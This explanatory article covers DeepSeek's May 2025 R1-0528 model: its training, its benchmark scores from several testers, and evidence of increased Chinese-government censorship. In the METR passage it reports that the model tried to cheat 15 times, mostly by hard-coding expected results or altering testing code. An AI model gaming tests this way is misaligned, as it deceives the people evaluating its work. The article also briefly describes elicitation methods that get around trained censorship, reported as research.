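# DeepSeek-R1-0528: the May 2025 update to R1, its censorship and the question of Gemini training data

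## What DeepSeek released in May 2025

DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025 (hence "0528"). It is an update of DeepSeek-R1, the model that had made the company famous four months earlier. Within days, outsiders claimed that the new model avoided topics sensitive to the Chinese government more often than DeepSeek's earlier models had, and that DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of Google's Gemini models. Both claims concern the model's training, about which DeepSeek published very little.

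DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released the original R1 on 20 January 2025, and the model matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies train on, then lost $589 billion of market value in a day, the largest such loss in stock market history according to *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026). Investors had assumed that better AI needed ever more computing power, and R1 put that in doubt.

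### Reasoning models and how DeepSeek trains them

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write out intermediate steps before its answer, and the text of those steps is the reasoning trace. DeepSeek shows the trace to users. The programmer Simon Willison printed one in full from the smaller model that accompanied R1-0528, after asking for a drawing, in code, of a pelican on a bicycle. As Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, shows, the trace splits the bird into body, beak, eye, feet and wings, turns it to face right, fixes coordinates and settles on an ellipse for the body. Only then does the drawing code begin. (The picture was poor.)

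Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training is everything after that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a reward signal makes good ones more likely.

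For R1, DeepSeek leaned on reinforcement learning to an unusual degree. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first version, R1-Zero, that skipped the imitation stage. For each mathematics or coding question the model generated 16 answers. A simple rule scored each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution, and the training procedure then computed how far each answer stood above or below its group:

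$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r* is an answer's reward and *A* is its "advantage". Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The model had no example solutions to copy. Its traces grew longer by themselves as training went on, with more checking and backtracking.

R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added more stages when training R1: training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning that also covered ordinary writing, and a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek trained a separate scoring model for harmlessness on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. Post-training therefore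 affects both how a model reasons and what it refuses to write.

### The release

DeepSeek released the new model quietly. It notified a user group on the evening of 28 May, Beijing time, according to *新版 DeepSeek-R1-0528 对比旧版区别在哪* by the Chinese AI vendor 302.AI. A company representative told a WeChat group that DeepSeek had finished a "minor trial upgrade" and that users could start testing it. The weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the early hours of 29 May in Shanghai, when it was still 28 May in Europe and America. Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek releases an update to its reasoning model* (2025) noted that they came with no description or comparison with other models. Accounts of the formal announcement differ by a few hours. 302.AI dates it to 29 May, while Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* (2025) places both the posting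 and the announcement on Wednesday 28 May. The entry in DeepSeek's *Change Log* is also dated 28 May.

R1-0528 has open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published the numbers the model acquired in training, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. DeepSeek released it under the MIT License, a short, permissive licence that allows commercial use. The model card, the documentation page that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, adds that users may also distil the model (explained below). Other companies soon offered it too. GitHub (2025) had it in its model catalogue by 4 June, and Google Cloud's *DeepSeek R1 (0528)* gives a release date of 8 July. Nvidia hosted the model and also made a compressed version.

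R1-0528's main model has 671 billion parameters (also called weights). Some sources give 685 billion because the files contain a further 14 billion in a module that predicts additional tokens ahead, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 inference benchmarks* explains. Willison, among others, mistook the larger figure for growth since January. Only about 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, because R1-0528 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component selects eight of them for each token, while one more expert handles every token. Each token therefore needs a fraction of the usual computation for a model this large, but the computer must still hold all the parameters in memory, and Willison could not run the full model at home.

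### What DeepSeek changed, and what it left out

On the model card, DeepSeek called R1-0528 a "minor version upgrade" and described its performance as approaching that of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The upgrade was minor in that DeepSeek kept the original R1's base model and changed only the post-training, according to the release notice in Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*. Organisations that ran their own copy of R1 only had to swap in the new weights and one configuration file.

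DeepSeek described the post-training in one sentence, saying that it had used more computation and introduced "algorithmic optimization mechanisms". The new model's reasoning traces are about twice as long. On a set of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-0528 used an average of 23,000 tokens per question, compared with 12,000 for the original R1. DeepSeek warned paying customers that complex tasks might consume more tokens than before.

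Several of the other changes matter mostly to programmers:

- R1-0528 accepts a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation. DeepSeek's own, for its website and app, consists of two lines in Chinese which give the assistant's name, its maker and the day's date. It contains no instruction about subject matter.
- It supports function calling, in which the model outputs a request for some outside program, such as a search engine, to run.
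- It can return answers in JSON, a structured format that other software can read.
- Developers no longer need to insert a marker at the start of the output to force the model to reason first.

DeepSeek also reported that the model hallucinates less (makes fewer confident false statements) and writes code for better-looking web pages and games. Some of the changes addressed limitations of the original R1, which Guo and colleagues say included weak structured output and an inability to use tools.

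DeepSeek disclosed much less about R1-0528 than about the original R1. For the original, it published a long paper with the reward formulas, the learning rates and the number of training steps. For R1-0528 it published no paper, and the model card refers readers to the old one. DeepSeek did not disclose how much computation it had added, which algorithms it had changed, what questions it had trained the model on or whether any of the example answers came from other companies' models. Nvidia's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), a web page about the model, lists the properties of the training data as "Undisclosed". Teortaxes, an online commentator who follows DeepSeek closely, thought a new paper was unnecessary because the January papers had already covered the methods. That may be true of the algorithms, but without information about the data, outsiders who wanted to know why the model behaved as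 it did had to work backwards from its outputs.

### The small model and distillation

Alongside the full model, DeepSeek released a much smaller one, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the smaller model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

1. R1-0528, the "teacher", receives a large set of questions and produces a reasoning trace and an answer for each.
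2. DeepSeek takes a "student", here Qwen3 8B Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has had no post-training.
3. The student reads each question and then, token by token, predicts the teacher's text. Wherever it gives a low probability to the token that the teacher actually produced, the training procedure adjusts its weights to raise that probability.
4. After enough examples the student produces traces in the teacher's manner on questions that neither has seen.

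The resulting model has Alibaba's architecture and R1-0528's reasoning style. DeepSeek did not say how many traces it used. In January it had trained six student models this way, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. In May there was only one, and Willison wondered whether licensing was a reason for leaving out Llama, since Qwen 3 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and Meta attaches more conditions to its models.

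The 8-billion-parameter model is attractive because it costs little to run. Willison ran it on a laptop, and a Reddit user got it working on an iPhone, though the phone became very hot. It is less clear how much of the teacher's ability the model retains. DeepSeek reported excellent mathematics scores, but a developer who posts as Kalomaze objected that no model trained purely by imitation is good, because small errors compound over a long trace and only reinforcement learning teaches a model to recover from them.

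DeepSeek had permission to use both models in this distillation. Alibaba's licence lets others build on Qwen, and the teacher model was DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek also lets anyone, including rivals, train on R1-0528's traces without asking. Companies that sell access to closed models often forbid customers, in their terms of service, to use the outputs to build competing models. Training on those outputs involves the same technique but can breach the contract, and some observers suspected DeepSeek of having done this with Gemini.

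### A muted reception

The markets and the press took little notice of R1-0528. A long review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, reported that a search of the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* found no articles about the release. Nvidia's shares rose by about 4 per cent in a day. One day's share price is weak evidence, but the rise was hard to reconcile with the idea that a good model from DeepSeek was in itself a disaster for Nvidia.

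Zvi's explanation is that January was the anomaly. Commentators had compared the famous $6 million, which covered only the computation for training V3, with the entire budgets of American laboratories. DeepSeek's free app had also shown the model's reasoning, which few people had seen before, and it had launched just ahead of the American competitors' next models. By May, reasoning models were common. Many people were also waiting for a successor named R2. Reuters had reported in March that it was originally due in May. Some asked whether R1-0528 was R2 under a humbler name, but Zvi thought it wasn't.

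Teortaxes instead thought the May model was "just what R1 was supposed to be as a product". In this view, DeepSeek had rushed out both V3 and the original R1 with very little post-training (Teortaxes guessed perhaps $1 million's worth for R1), and the later updates were the versions it would have released first with more time and people. The theory fits the facts reasonably well, since the base model did not change and several of the new features correct faults that DeepSeek had acknowledged. But it is still an outsider's inference.

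### What replaced it

R1-0528 was available only briefly in DeepSeek's own products. Programmers reach the company's reasoning model through an API under a fixed name, "deepseek-reasoner", and DeepSeek changes the model behind that name whenever it has a better one. Questions sent to that name in June 2025 went to R1-0528, but by September a different model was answering them. Researchers who want the May model can still run the published weights.

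| Date | Model behind "deepseek-reasoner" | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Original R1 | First release |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Longer reasoning, JSON output, function calling |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1, thinking mode | One model that can answer with or without a trace, and much faster than R1-0528 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, thinking mode | Less mixing of Chinese and English, better coding and search |
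| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, thinking mode | Experimental version |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2, thinking mode | Successor to the experimental version |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash, thinking mode | Released together with V4-Pro |

R1-0528 was the last model in the R1 line. Twelve weeks after its release, DeepSeek replaced it with V3.1 and stopped offering a separate reasoning model. No R2 appeared in the change log. When DeepSeek released V4, it announced that it would retire the name "deepseek-reasoner" on 24 July 2026.

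## How well it performed in DeepSeek's tests and in outside tests

DeepSeek posted R1-0528's weights first and published its benchmark scores a little later, beside those of the original R1. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

| Benchmark | Task | Original R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | American school mathematics competition; every answer is a whole number | 79.8% | 91.4% |
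| AIME 2025 | The following year's competition | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| HMMT 2025 | A harder school competition, run by Harvard and MIT students | 41.7% | 79.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems dated August 2024 to May 2025 | 63.5% | 73.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing reported faults in real software | 49.2% | 57.6% |
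| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 27.8% |

DeepSeek let the model write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, according to the model card on Hugging Face. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so on benchmarks where this matters DeepSeek generated 16 answers to each question and took the average:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{16}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, and *c* is how many of the 16 answers to a given question were correct. The averaging matters for AIME because it has only 30 questions a year, so one lucky answer in a single run would add more than three points.

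Scores rose most in competition mathematics and hardly changed on tests of broad knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, the score rose from 84.0 to 85.0 per cent. This pattern is expected from an update that does not change the base model, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining.

AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 took place in February 2025, after the original R1 came out and before R1-0528 did, so their questions could have been in only the new model's training data. Outsiders cannot tell whether this inflated the gains in mathematics because they do not have the training questions.

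### Fewer hallucinations and a lower SimpleQA score

SimpleQA is the only test in the table on which the new model did worse, yet DeepSeek announced that it hallucinated less. Both can be true because they concern different tasks. DeepSeek said on WeChat that hallucinations fell by about 45 to 50 per cent in tasks such as rewriting and summarising, GDN Online reported. In those tasks the user supplies a text, and a hallucination is a statement that the text does not support. In SimpleQA the model must answer from memory, and reasoning cannot supply an obscure date that it never learned in pretraining. R1-0528 answered 92.3 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly when DeepSeek later let it search the web, according to DeepSeek's results on an NVIDIA page.

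DeepSeek also reported only the share of correct answers, which doesn't show whether the model made fewer false statements. A model can do that without scoring any higher if it admits more often that it doesn't know.

The original R1 was weak at summarising. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports a hallucination rate of 14.3 per cent for R1, against 3.9 per cent for V3, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. If the reduction DeepSeek reported carried over to Vectara's test, R1-0528 would still hallucinate nearly twice as often as V3.

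### What the longer reasoning costs

DeepSeek attributed the rise in the AIME 2025 score to "enhanced thinking depth" and pointed to the increase from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question. This is plausible, because a model with a longer trace has more room to check its work and try another method. But DeepSeek published no test that isolates the effect, such as measuring the new model's accuracy with its reasoning cut off at 12,000 tokens. Results from its next model, V3.1, are some evidence that R1-0528 used more tokens than it needed. In *DeepSeek 3.1*, Willison reports Drew Breunig's observation that V3.1 got the same scores as R1-0528 with 25 to 50 per cent fewer tokens, at least on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

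The extra tokens make answers more expensive and slower. At DeepSeek's launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens, an AIME question cost about 5 cents, compared with under 3 cents for the 12,000 tokens the original R1 used. The wait is more noticeable than the expense. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 (May '25)* lists an output speed of 27 tokens per second, at which 23,000 tokens take 14 minutes, although some hosts were several times faster. The increase in tokens was smaller on easier material. Across all the tests in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025), R1-0528 used 40 per cent more tokens than its predecessor, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used more still.

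### What outside testers found

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, ran its own tests within days and got lower scores than DeepSeek's. Zvi reproduced Epoch's results. For competition mathematics, Epoch used a mock AIME, a practice paper in the style of the real exam. It put the margin of error for R1-0528 at 2 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 on the mock AIME. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*, a page the group keeps up to date, repeats the new model's scores but now lists the original R1 at 69 per cent on GPQA Diamond, down from the 72 Epoch first reported.

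The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published scores for both versions of R1 in a December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | CAISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, original R1 | 71.5% | 72.6% | 69% |
| GPQA Diamond, R1-0528 | 81.0% | 81.3% | 76% |
| Mock AIME, original R1 | – | 58.3% | 53% |
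| Mock AIME, R1-0528 | – | 73.3% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified, original R1 | 49.2% | 25.4% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, R1-0528 | 57.6% | 44.6% | 33% |

Every tester who ran both versions on these benchmarks found that the new one was better. On GPQA Diamond, Zvi was inclined to believe Epoch's 76 per cent over DeepSeek's 81 per cent, because a company chooses which benchmarks to show and how to run them. CAISI's later result supports DeepSeek's figure. CAISI had no obvious motive to flatter a Chinese company. The Trump administration had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and when it published its first DeepSeek results in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates". Part of the gap on the mock AIME arose because CAISI used the 2025 paper, while Epoch used 2024 and 2025 together.

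CAISI also tested security in September and found that DeepSeek's models, including R1-0528, were far easier than American models to hijack or to persuade to comply with harmful requests.

### Three scores on one benchmark

The testers' results differed most on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers checked that each problem is clear and solvable. The model receives the report and the project's code and must produce a patch, which is a set of edits. The patch counts as correct if the project then passes its tests. DeepSeek reported that R1-0528 solved 57.6 per cent of the problems, while CAISI reported 44.6 per cent and Epoch 33 per cent.

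Most of the difference probably comes from the scaffold, the software around the model. A language model only outputs text, so another program has to show it files, apply its edits and run commands. Some scaffolds follow a fixed workflow. Agentless, for example, prompts the model to identify the parts of the code that look relevant, requests several candidate patches and then selects one. Other scaffolds let the model act as an agent, choosing at each step what to open, edit or run, and when to submit. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the score. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the older model GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the tasks with Agentless, twice its previous score, though the earlier result came from a different scaffold and the original, unfiltered set of tasks.

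DeepSeek's 57.6 per cent looks like a fixed-workflow score. The model card does not name the scaffold, but Wizwand's *Code Evaluation on SWE Verified Agentless*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists the figure under Agentless. Better evidence came from DeepSeek itself. When it released V3.1 in August 2025, it gave R1-0528 a new score of 44.6 per cent in "agent mode", in a table that Replicate's *DeepSeek V3.1* reproduces. The score had dropped by 13 points without any change to the model. (That the new figure equals CAISI's is probably a coincidence, because the two organisations disagree by 11 points about V3.1.)

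Epoch also used an agent scaffold, based on one called SWE-agent. It observed that R1-0528 explored and edited files competently but often submitted patches without checking them properly. This puzzled a developer who posts as xjdr, who had found the model "verbose and overly thorough" in more elaborate workflows, and Teortaxes doubted that the scaffold suited it. If they are right, the 33 per cent score understates what the model could do with a better setup. Epoch has since replaced much of the software. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a significant upgrade in February 2026, so the old score isn't comparable with recent ones, and the page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

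The other possible causes are smaller. Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones that work on its computers. A score of 33 per cent means about 160 solved, and if R1-0528 had solved all 16 missing tasks as well, it would have reached 35. Chance accounts for a similar amount. With *N* tasks and a success rate of *p*, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{484}} \approx 0.021$$

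or about two points, which is also the margin that Epoch reported. Token limits may matter more, since a model that reasons at length can run out before it submits anything. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI warned that its own SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' and named the token budget as a likely reason, along with the scaffold and the system prompt.

The choice of scaffold also changes how large the improvement looks. DeepSeek's figures show a gain of 8 points over the original R1, and CAISI's show 19. The original could not use tools, which would have handicapped it badly as an agent. Scores from different testers are therefore a poor basis for ranking models. To compare the models themselves, SWE-bench runs each one in the same minimal agent.

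### More failed runs on WeirdML

Håvard Ihle's WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the model must write a program that learns to reassemble images cut into nine shuffled pieces. The model gets five submissions, sees its accuracy and any error messages after each one, and is scored on the best.

Ihle found no improvement over the original R1. The new model produced many strong results, but its failure rate was 45 per cent, up from 30, often because of odd syntax errors or repeated tokens. Ihle used the temperature (the setting for randomness) that DeepSeek recommends, so a poor choice of temperature was not the cause. On a second version of the benchmark, with thirteen more tasks, Epoch AI lists a higher score for R1-0528 than for the original, 42 per cent against 36. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a later post from the WeirdML project,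 concluded that the new R1 had not caught up with OpenAI's o1, let alone o3.

### Did it approach o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro?

The best independent support for DeepSeek's claim came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same seven tests on all leading models and combines the results into an index. R1-0528 scored 68, up from 60, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and two points behind o3. It also matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on the company's coding index. Xjdr found the model "mostly interchangeable" with Gemini and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in daily work. R1-0528 beat Opus 4 on three of CAISI's eight tests, scoring 81.3 per cent to 78.8 on GPQA Diamond, 73.3 to 66.7 on the mock AIME and 87.6 to 82.2 on SMT 2025, another mathematics test.

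Epoch's results are less favourable. On its mock AIME, R1-0528 scored 66 per cent and o3 scored 84. On GPQA Diamond, R1-0528 scored 76 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84. The forecaster Peter Wildeford estimated that DeepSeek was four or five months behind the best American models on mathematics and science questions, but 11 months behind on SWE-bench Verified. The 11-month estimate relies on Epoch's score of 33 per cent, which is subject to the doubts about the scaffold.

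However, other tests of long tasks suggest the same thing. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time. It estimated 31 minutes for R1-0528, 27 for the original R1 and 92 for o3, and judged DeepSeek's mid-2025 models to be about level with the best models of late 2024. The margins of error are wide (13 to 64 minutes for R1-0528), and METR spent only about a day per model on getting good performance out of it. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was 3.8 minutes for R1-0528 and 4.3 for the original. This difference is too small to mean much by itself, but it is consistent with Ihle's view that the new model is cleverer but less dependable. METR also found 15 attempts to cheat by R1-0528 in 1,048 runs, compared with two by the original R1. Most attempts involved hard-coding the expected test results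 or altering the testing code.

In DeepSeek's own August table, whose columns it labels on its V3.1 model card, R1-0528 scores lower on two agent tests than the March version of V3, which does no extended reasoning. It scores 44.6 per cent against 45.4 on SWE-bench Verified, and 5.7 against 13.3 on Terminal-bench, a set of command-line tasks. The additional reasoning gave R1-0528 no advantage on agent work. Describing it as "approaching" o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was fair for self-contained exam questions but too generous for jobs that take many steps.

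### The small model

DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own finished version of the same base model, scored 76.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, nearly thirty times the size, scored 85.7. On AIME 2025, the distilled model scored 76.3 per cent, nine points above Qwen3-8B but below Qwen3-235B's 81.5.

The advantage did not extend to science. DeepSeek's small model scored 61.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 62.0 and 20 points below its teacher, R1-0528. On LiveCodeBench it scored 60.5 per cent, compared with 66.5 for Qwen3-235B. Artificial Analysis tested it independently and gave it 52 on its index, one point more than Qwen3-8B, a difference it thought users were unlikely to notice. More impressively, the model matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model from January. Training on R1-0528's traces had made the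 small model much better at competition mathematics but left it otherwise about level with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

### DeepSeek's scores a year later

None of these scores is close to the best today. Epoch AI ranked R1-0528 seventh of 119 models at its release and now places it 123rd of 247. The longest METR time horizon on Epoch's page is over 17 hours.

CAISI tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It scored 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, 97 on the mock AIME and 74 on SWE-bench Verified, where R1-0528 had scored 44.6 in its tests. The disagreement over how close DeepSeek was to the leaders continued. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as two-month-old American models, while CAISI, which included tests that are not public, put it about eight months behind.

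## Tests of what it would say about China

DeepSeek published no test results for political questions. The claim that R1-0528 was more heavily censored than its predecessors comes from SpeechMap, which the pseudonymous developer xlr8harder runs with volunteers and donations. The project measures whether language models will help people write contentious political speech. Its stated rationale is that people increasingly use AI to write, search and argue, so a model that avoids a subject limits what its users can easily express.

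### How SpeechMap works

1. SpeechMap sends the model a request to write something. For a proposal such as raising the American voting age to 30, it might ask for an explanation of the supposed benefits, a passionate speech in favour or a satire of the critics.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads the request and the response and writes a short analysis of whether the response did what the user wanted. In 2025 the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o.
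3. The judge picks a label. "Complete" means that the model did the task, "denial" that it openly refused, and "evasive" that it produced something else, such as a lecture or a change of subject.
4. SpeechMap adds up the labels. Its headline score is the percentage of complete responses.

SpeechMap put a smaller set of 50 prompts on China to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish. Finnish served as a control because neither government has much of a stake in it.

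In late May 2025 xlr8harder, who also thought the new model's reasoning traces read like Gemini's, said R1-0528 was the most censored DeepSeek model yet on criticism of the Chinese government. In one exchange, the model cited the internment camps in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs, as an example of a human rights abuse, although the question had not mentioned them. When xlr8harder asked about the camps directly, the model deflected.

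### One complete answer out of fifty

The numbers behind this became clearer in June, when Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, analysed SpeechMap's results. These are the figures for the 50 prompts in Chinese:

| Model | Complete | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 52% | 26 of 50 |
| Original R1 (January 2025) | 30% | 15 of 50 |
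| R1-0528 (May 2025) | 2% | 1 of 50 |

Most of R1-0528's other answers were evasive. Fifty prompts are not many, but the drop from 15 to 1 is too large to be luck. Both models faced the same prompts, so at most one prompt can have moved from incomplete to complete, and in that case 15 moved the other way. If each of those 16 changes were a coin toss, the chance of so lopsided a split would be

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 16}{2^{16}} \approx 0.0005$$

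or about one in 1,900. The earlier drop, from 26 to 15, is less certain, because many more prompts could have moved in both directions. The set also can't show how often R1-0528 evades questions about China in general. SpeechMap chose these prompts because they were sensitive, and a question about train times to Shanghai would presumably have gone better.

Colville calls many of the evasive answers "template responses", meaning stock official wording given in place of an answer. When a user asked the original R1 to list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea four months earlier, it gave a detailed reply with a slight official slant. R1-0528 began its reply by declaring that China's claims there are "well grounded in history and jurisprudence", then praised the country's approach as peaceful and responsible. The original R1 sometimes gave template responses too, but it more often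 explored the question first and steered the reader by leaving things out.

### English and Chinese

One finding in the same analysis seems to contradict xlr8harder's. Colville reports that R1-0528 was still relatively open in English, even slightly more so than the original R1. Its English and Chinese answers differed even on subjects that have little to do with China. When the China Media Project asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, the model explained them in detail, but in Chinese it replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States.

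The two accounts conflict only if xlr8harder's verdict was about English alone. If it covered all the languages together, fourteen fewer complete answers in Chinese would easily outweigh a slight gain in English. Colville gives a percentage only for the Chinese results. The safest reading is that R1-0528 became much more restrictive in Chinese, but there is little evidence that it became any more restrictive in English.

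Both versions of R1 repeated official Chinese positions even in English. They said that Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India administers and China claims, has been part of China "since ancient times".

### Can a language model judge evasion?

SpeechMap's results depend on which model labels the responses. When the project replaced GPT-4o with a cheaper model, it compared several candidates on 400 responses that GPT-4o had already labelled. SpeechMap reports that most candidates matched GPT-4o's label on a little under 80 per cent of them, and that "evasive" was the hardest label to get right. This matters here because most of R1-0528's answers about China were labelled evasive.

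The 80 per cent figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The sample was chosen to include many evasions, which make up only about 7 per cent of all SpeechMap's data. When the new judge assessed all 569,000 responses, it changed about 5 per cent of the labels. Two-thirds of the changes were between "complete" and "evasive", and they nearly cancelled out.

Random errors of this size cannot explain the results on China. Even if the judge mislabelled one answer in five, or ten of the 50, all ten mistakes would have to be in the same direction to account for most of the drop. A consistent bias, such as treating any official-sounding passage as evasion, would be more serious because the judge would mark down answers that also contained the facts. But the China Media Project put its own questions to the model, read the replies and found the same change.

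### CAISI's test

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, asked models questions about China and checked what percentage of Communist Party talking points each answer agreed with. The average is the model's "CCP alignment score". In December 2025 R1-0528 scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, and CAISI described it as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI had also tested the original R1, so this supports SpeechMap's finding that the May version was more censored than the original.

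CAISI gives R1-0528's English score only in a chart. The 7 per cent English score in the text is for Kimi K2 Thinking, the main subject of that evaluation.

The 26 per cent score cannot be compared directly with SpeechMap's 2 per cent, because the first is based on a count of official talking points and the second is the share of complete answers. An answer that changes the subject without repeating any official line fails SpeechMap's test but does not add to the count of talking points.

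CAISI had run a first version of the test in September, with 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American models did. It enlarged the question set before December, so the scores from the two rounds are not comparable.

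CAISI and SpeechMap both found R1-0528 to be the most restricted DeepSeek model they had tested. CAISI was looking for this kind of result, because its mandate under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan includes assessing "malign foreign influence" from the AI systems of America's adversaries. SpeechMap has no such mandate and does not appear to favor American companies, since its first ranking of 19 laboratories put OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. Because the two testers have such different motives, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

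### The 85 per cent figure

The 85 per cent refusal rate sometimes attributed to R1-0528 comes from a test of the original R1. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, gave that model about 1,360 sensitive prompts, and it censored or refused about 85 per cent of them, as nankezhou recounts in *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*. By April, Taiwan's foreign ministry was repeating the figure in a social media post, which Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reproduces, but R1-0528 did not come out until the end of May. Promptfoo chose topics that it expected the Chinese government to censor, so even for the original R1 the figure describes only that set of prompts.

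### In the weights or in the app

A company can censor a chatbot by training the model to avoid a subject, which puts the restriction in the weights and therefore in every copy of them. It can also add a separate filter that blocks questions or deletes answers. Chinese services do both. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in a study of how these services block content that training alone is too unreliable to satisfy China's strict censorship rules.

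Filtering is sometimes visible, as when journalists at the German broadcaster DW watched DeepSeek's own chatbot delete its replies about the Chinese leadership, even in English. On other subjects, the response depended on the language, and a question about the banning of the artist Ai Weiwei produced a detailed 700-word answer in English.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, on about 30 topics and found that questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same answers as questions in Mandarin. This does not necessarily contradict the China Media Project's findings, because a test of a finished chatbot includes whatever filters the company has added. A filter can apply equally to every language even if the underlying model's answers vary by language.

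Researchers can avoid DeepSeek's filters by running the open weights themselves. Audits of the original R1 had already shown that some of the censorship remains. One audit, R1dacted, attributed it to training, according to nankezhou. Another found Party slogans in R1's answers on cultural as well as political subjects, according to a research review by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also found official narratives in the output of locally run DeepSeek weights. DeepSeek's two-line system prompt cannot explain the template responses either.

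The censorship in the weights affects the model's answers more than the information it has learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes ways of getting censored Chinese models to answer truthfully. One is to omit the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model then continues the text as a document, and much of its training in how an assistant should behave has less effect. Another is to show it a few examples of honest answers first. The strongest of the methods that need no retraining also worked on R1-0528. This fits xlr8harder's finding that the model could bring up the Xinjiang camps unprompted but would not discuss them when asked.

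### Why it changed

V3, the original R1 and R1-0528 share a base model, so the differences between them must come from post-training. Some of the proposed explanations are stronger than others.

Chinese law is the best-documented explanation for the restrictions. Generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must tune their models accordingly before they can register them with the regulator, as ChinaTalk describes. The rules explain why a Chinese model has restrictions at all. But they were already in force when DeepSeek released V3 and the original R1, so they can't by themselves explain why the third model was so much stricter than the first.

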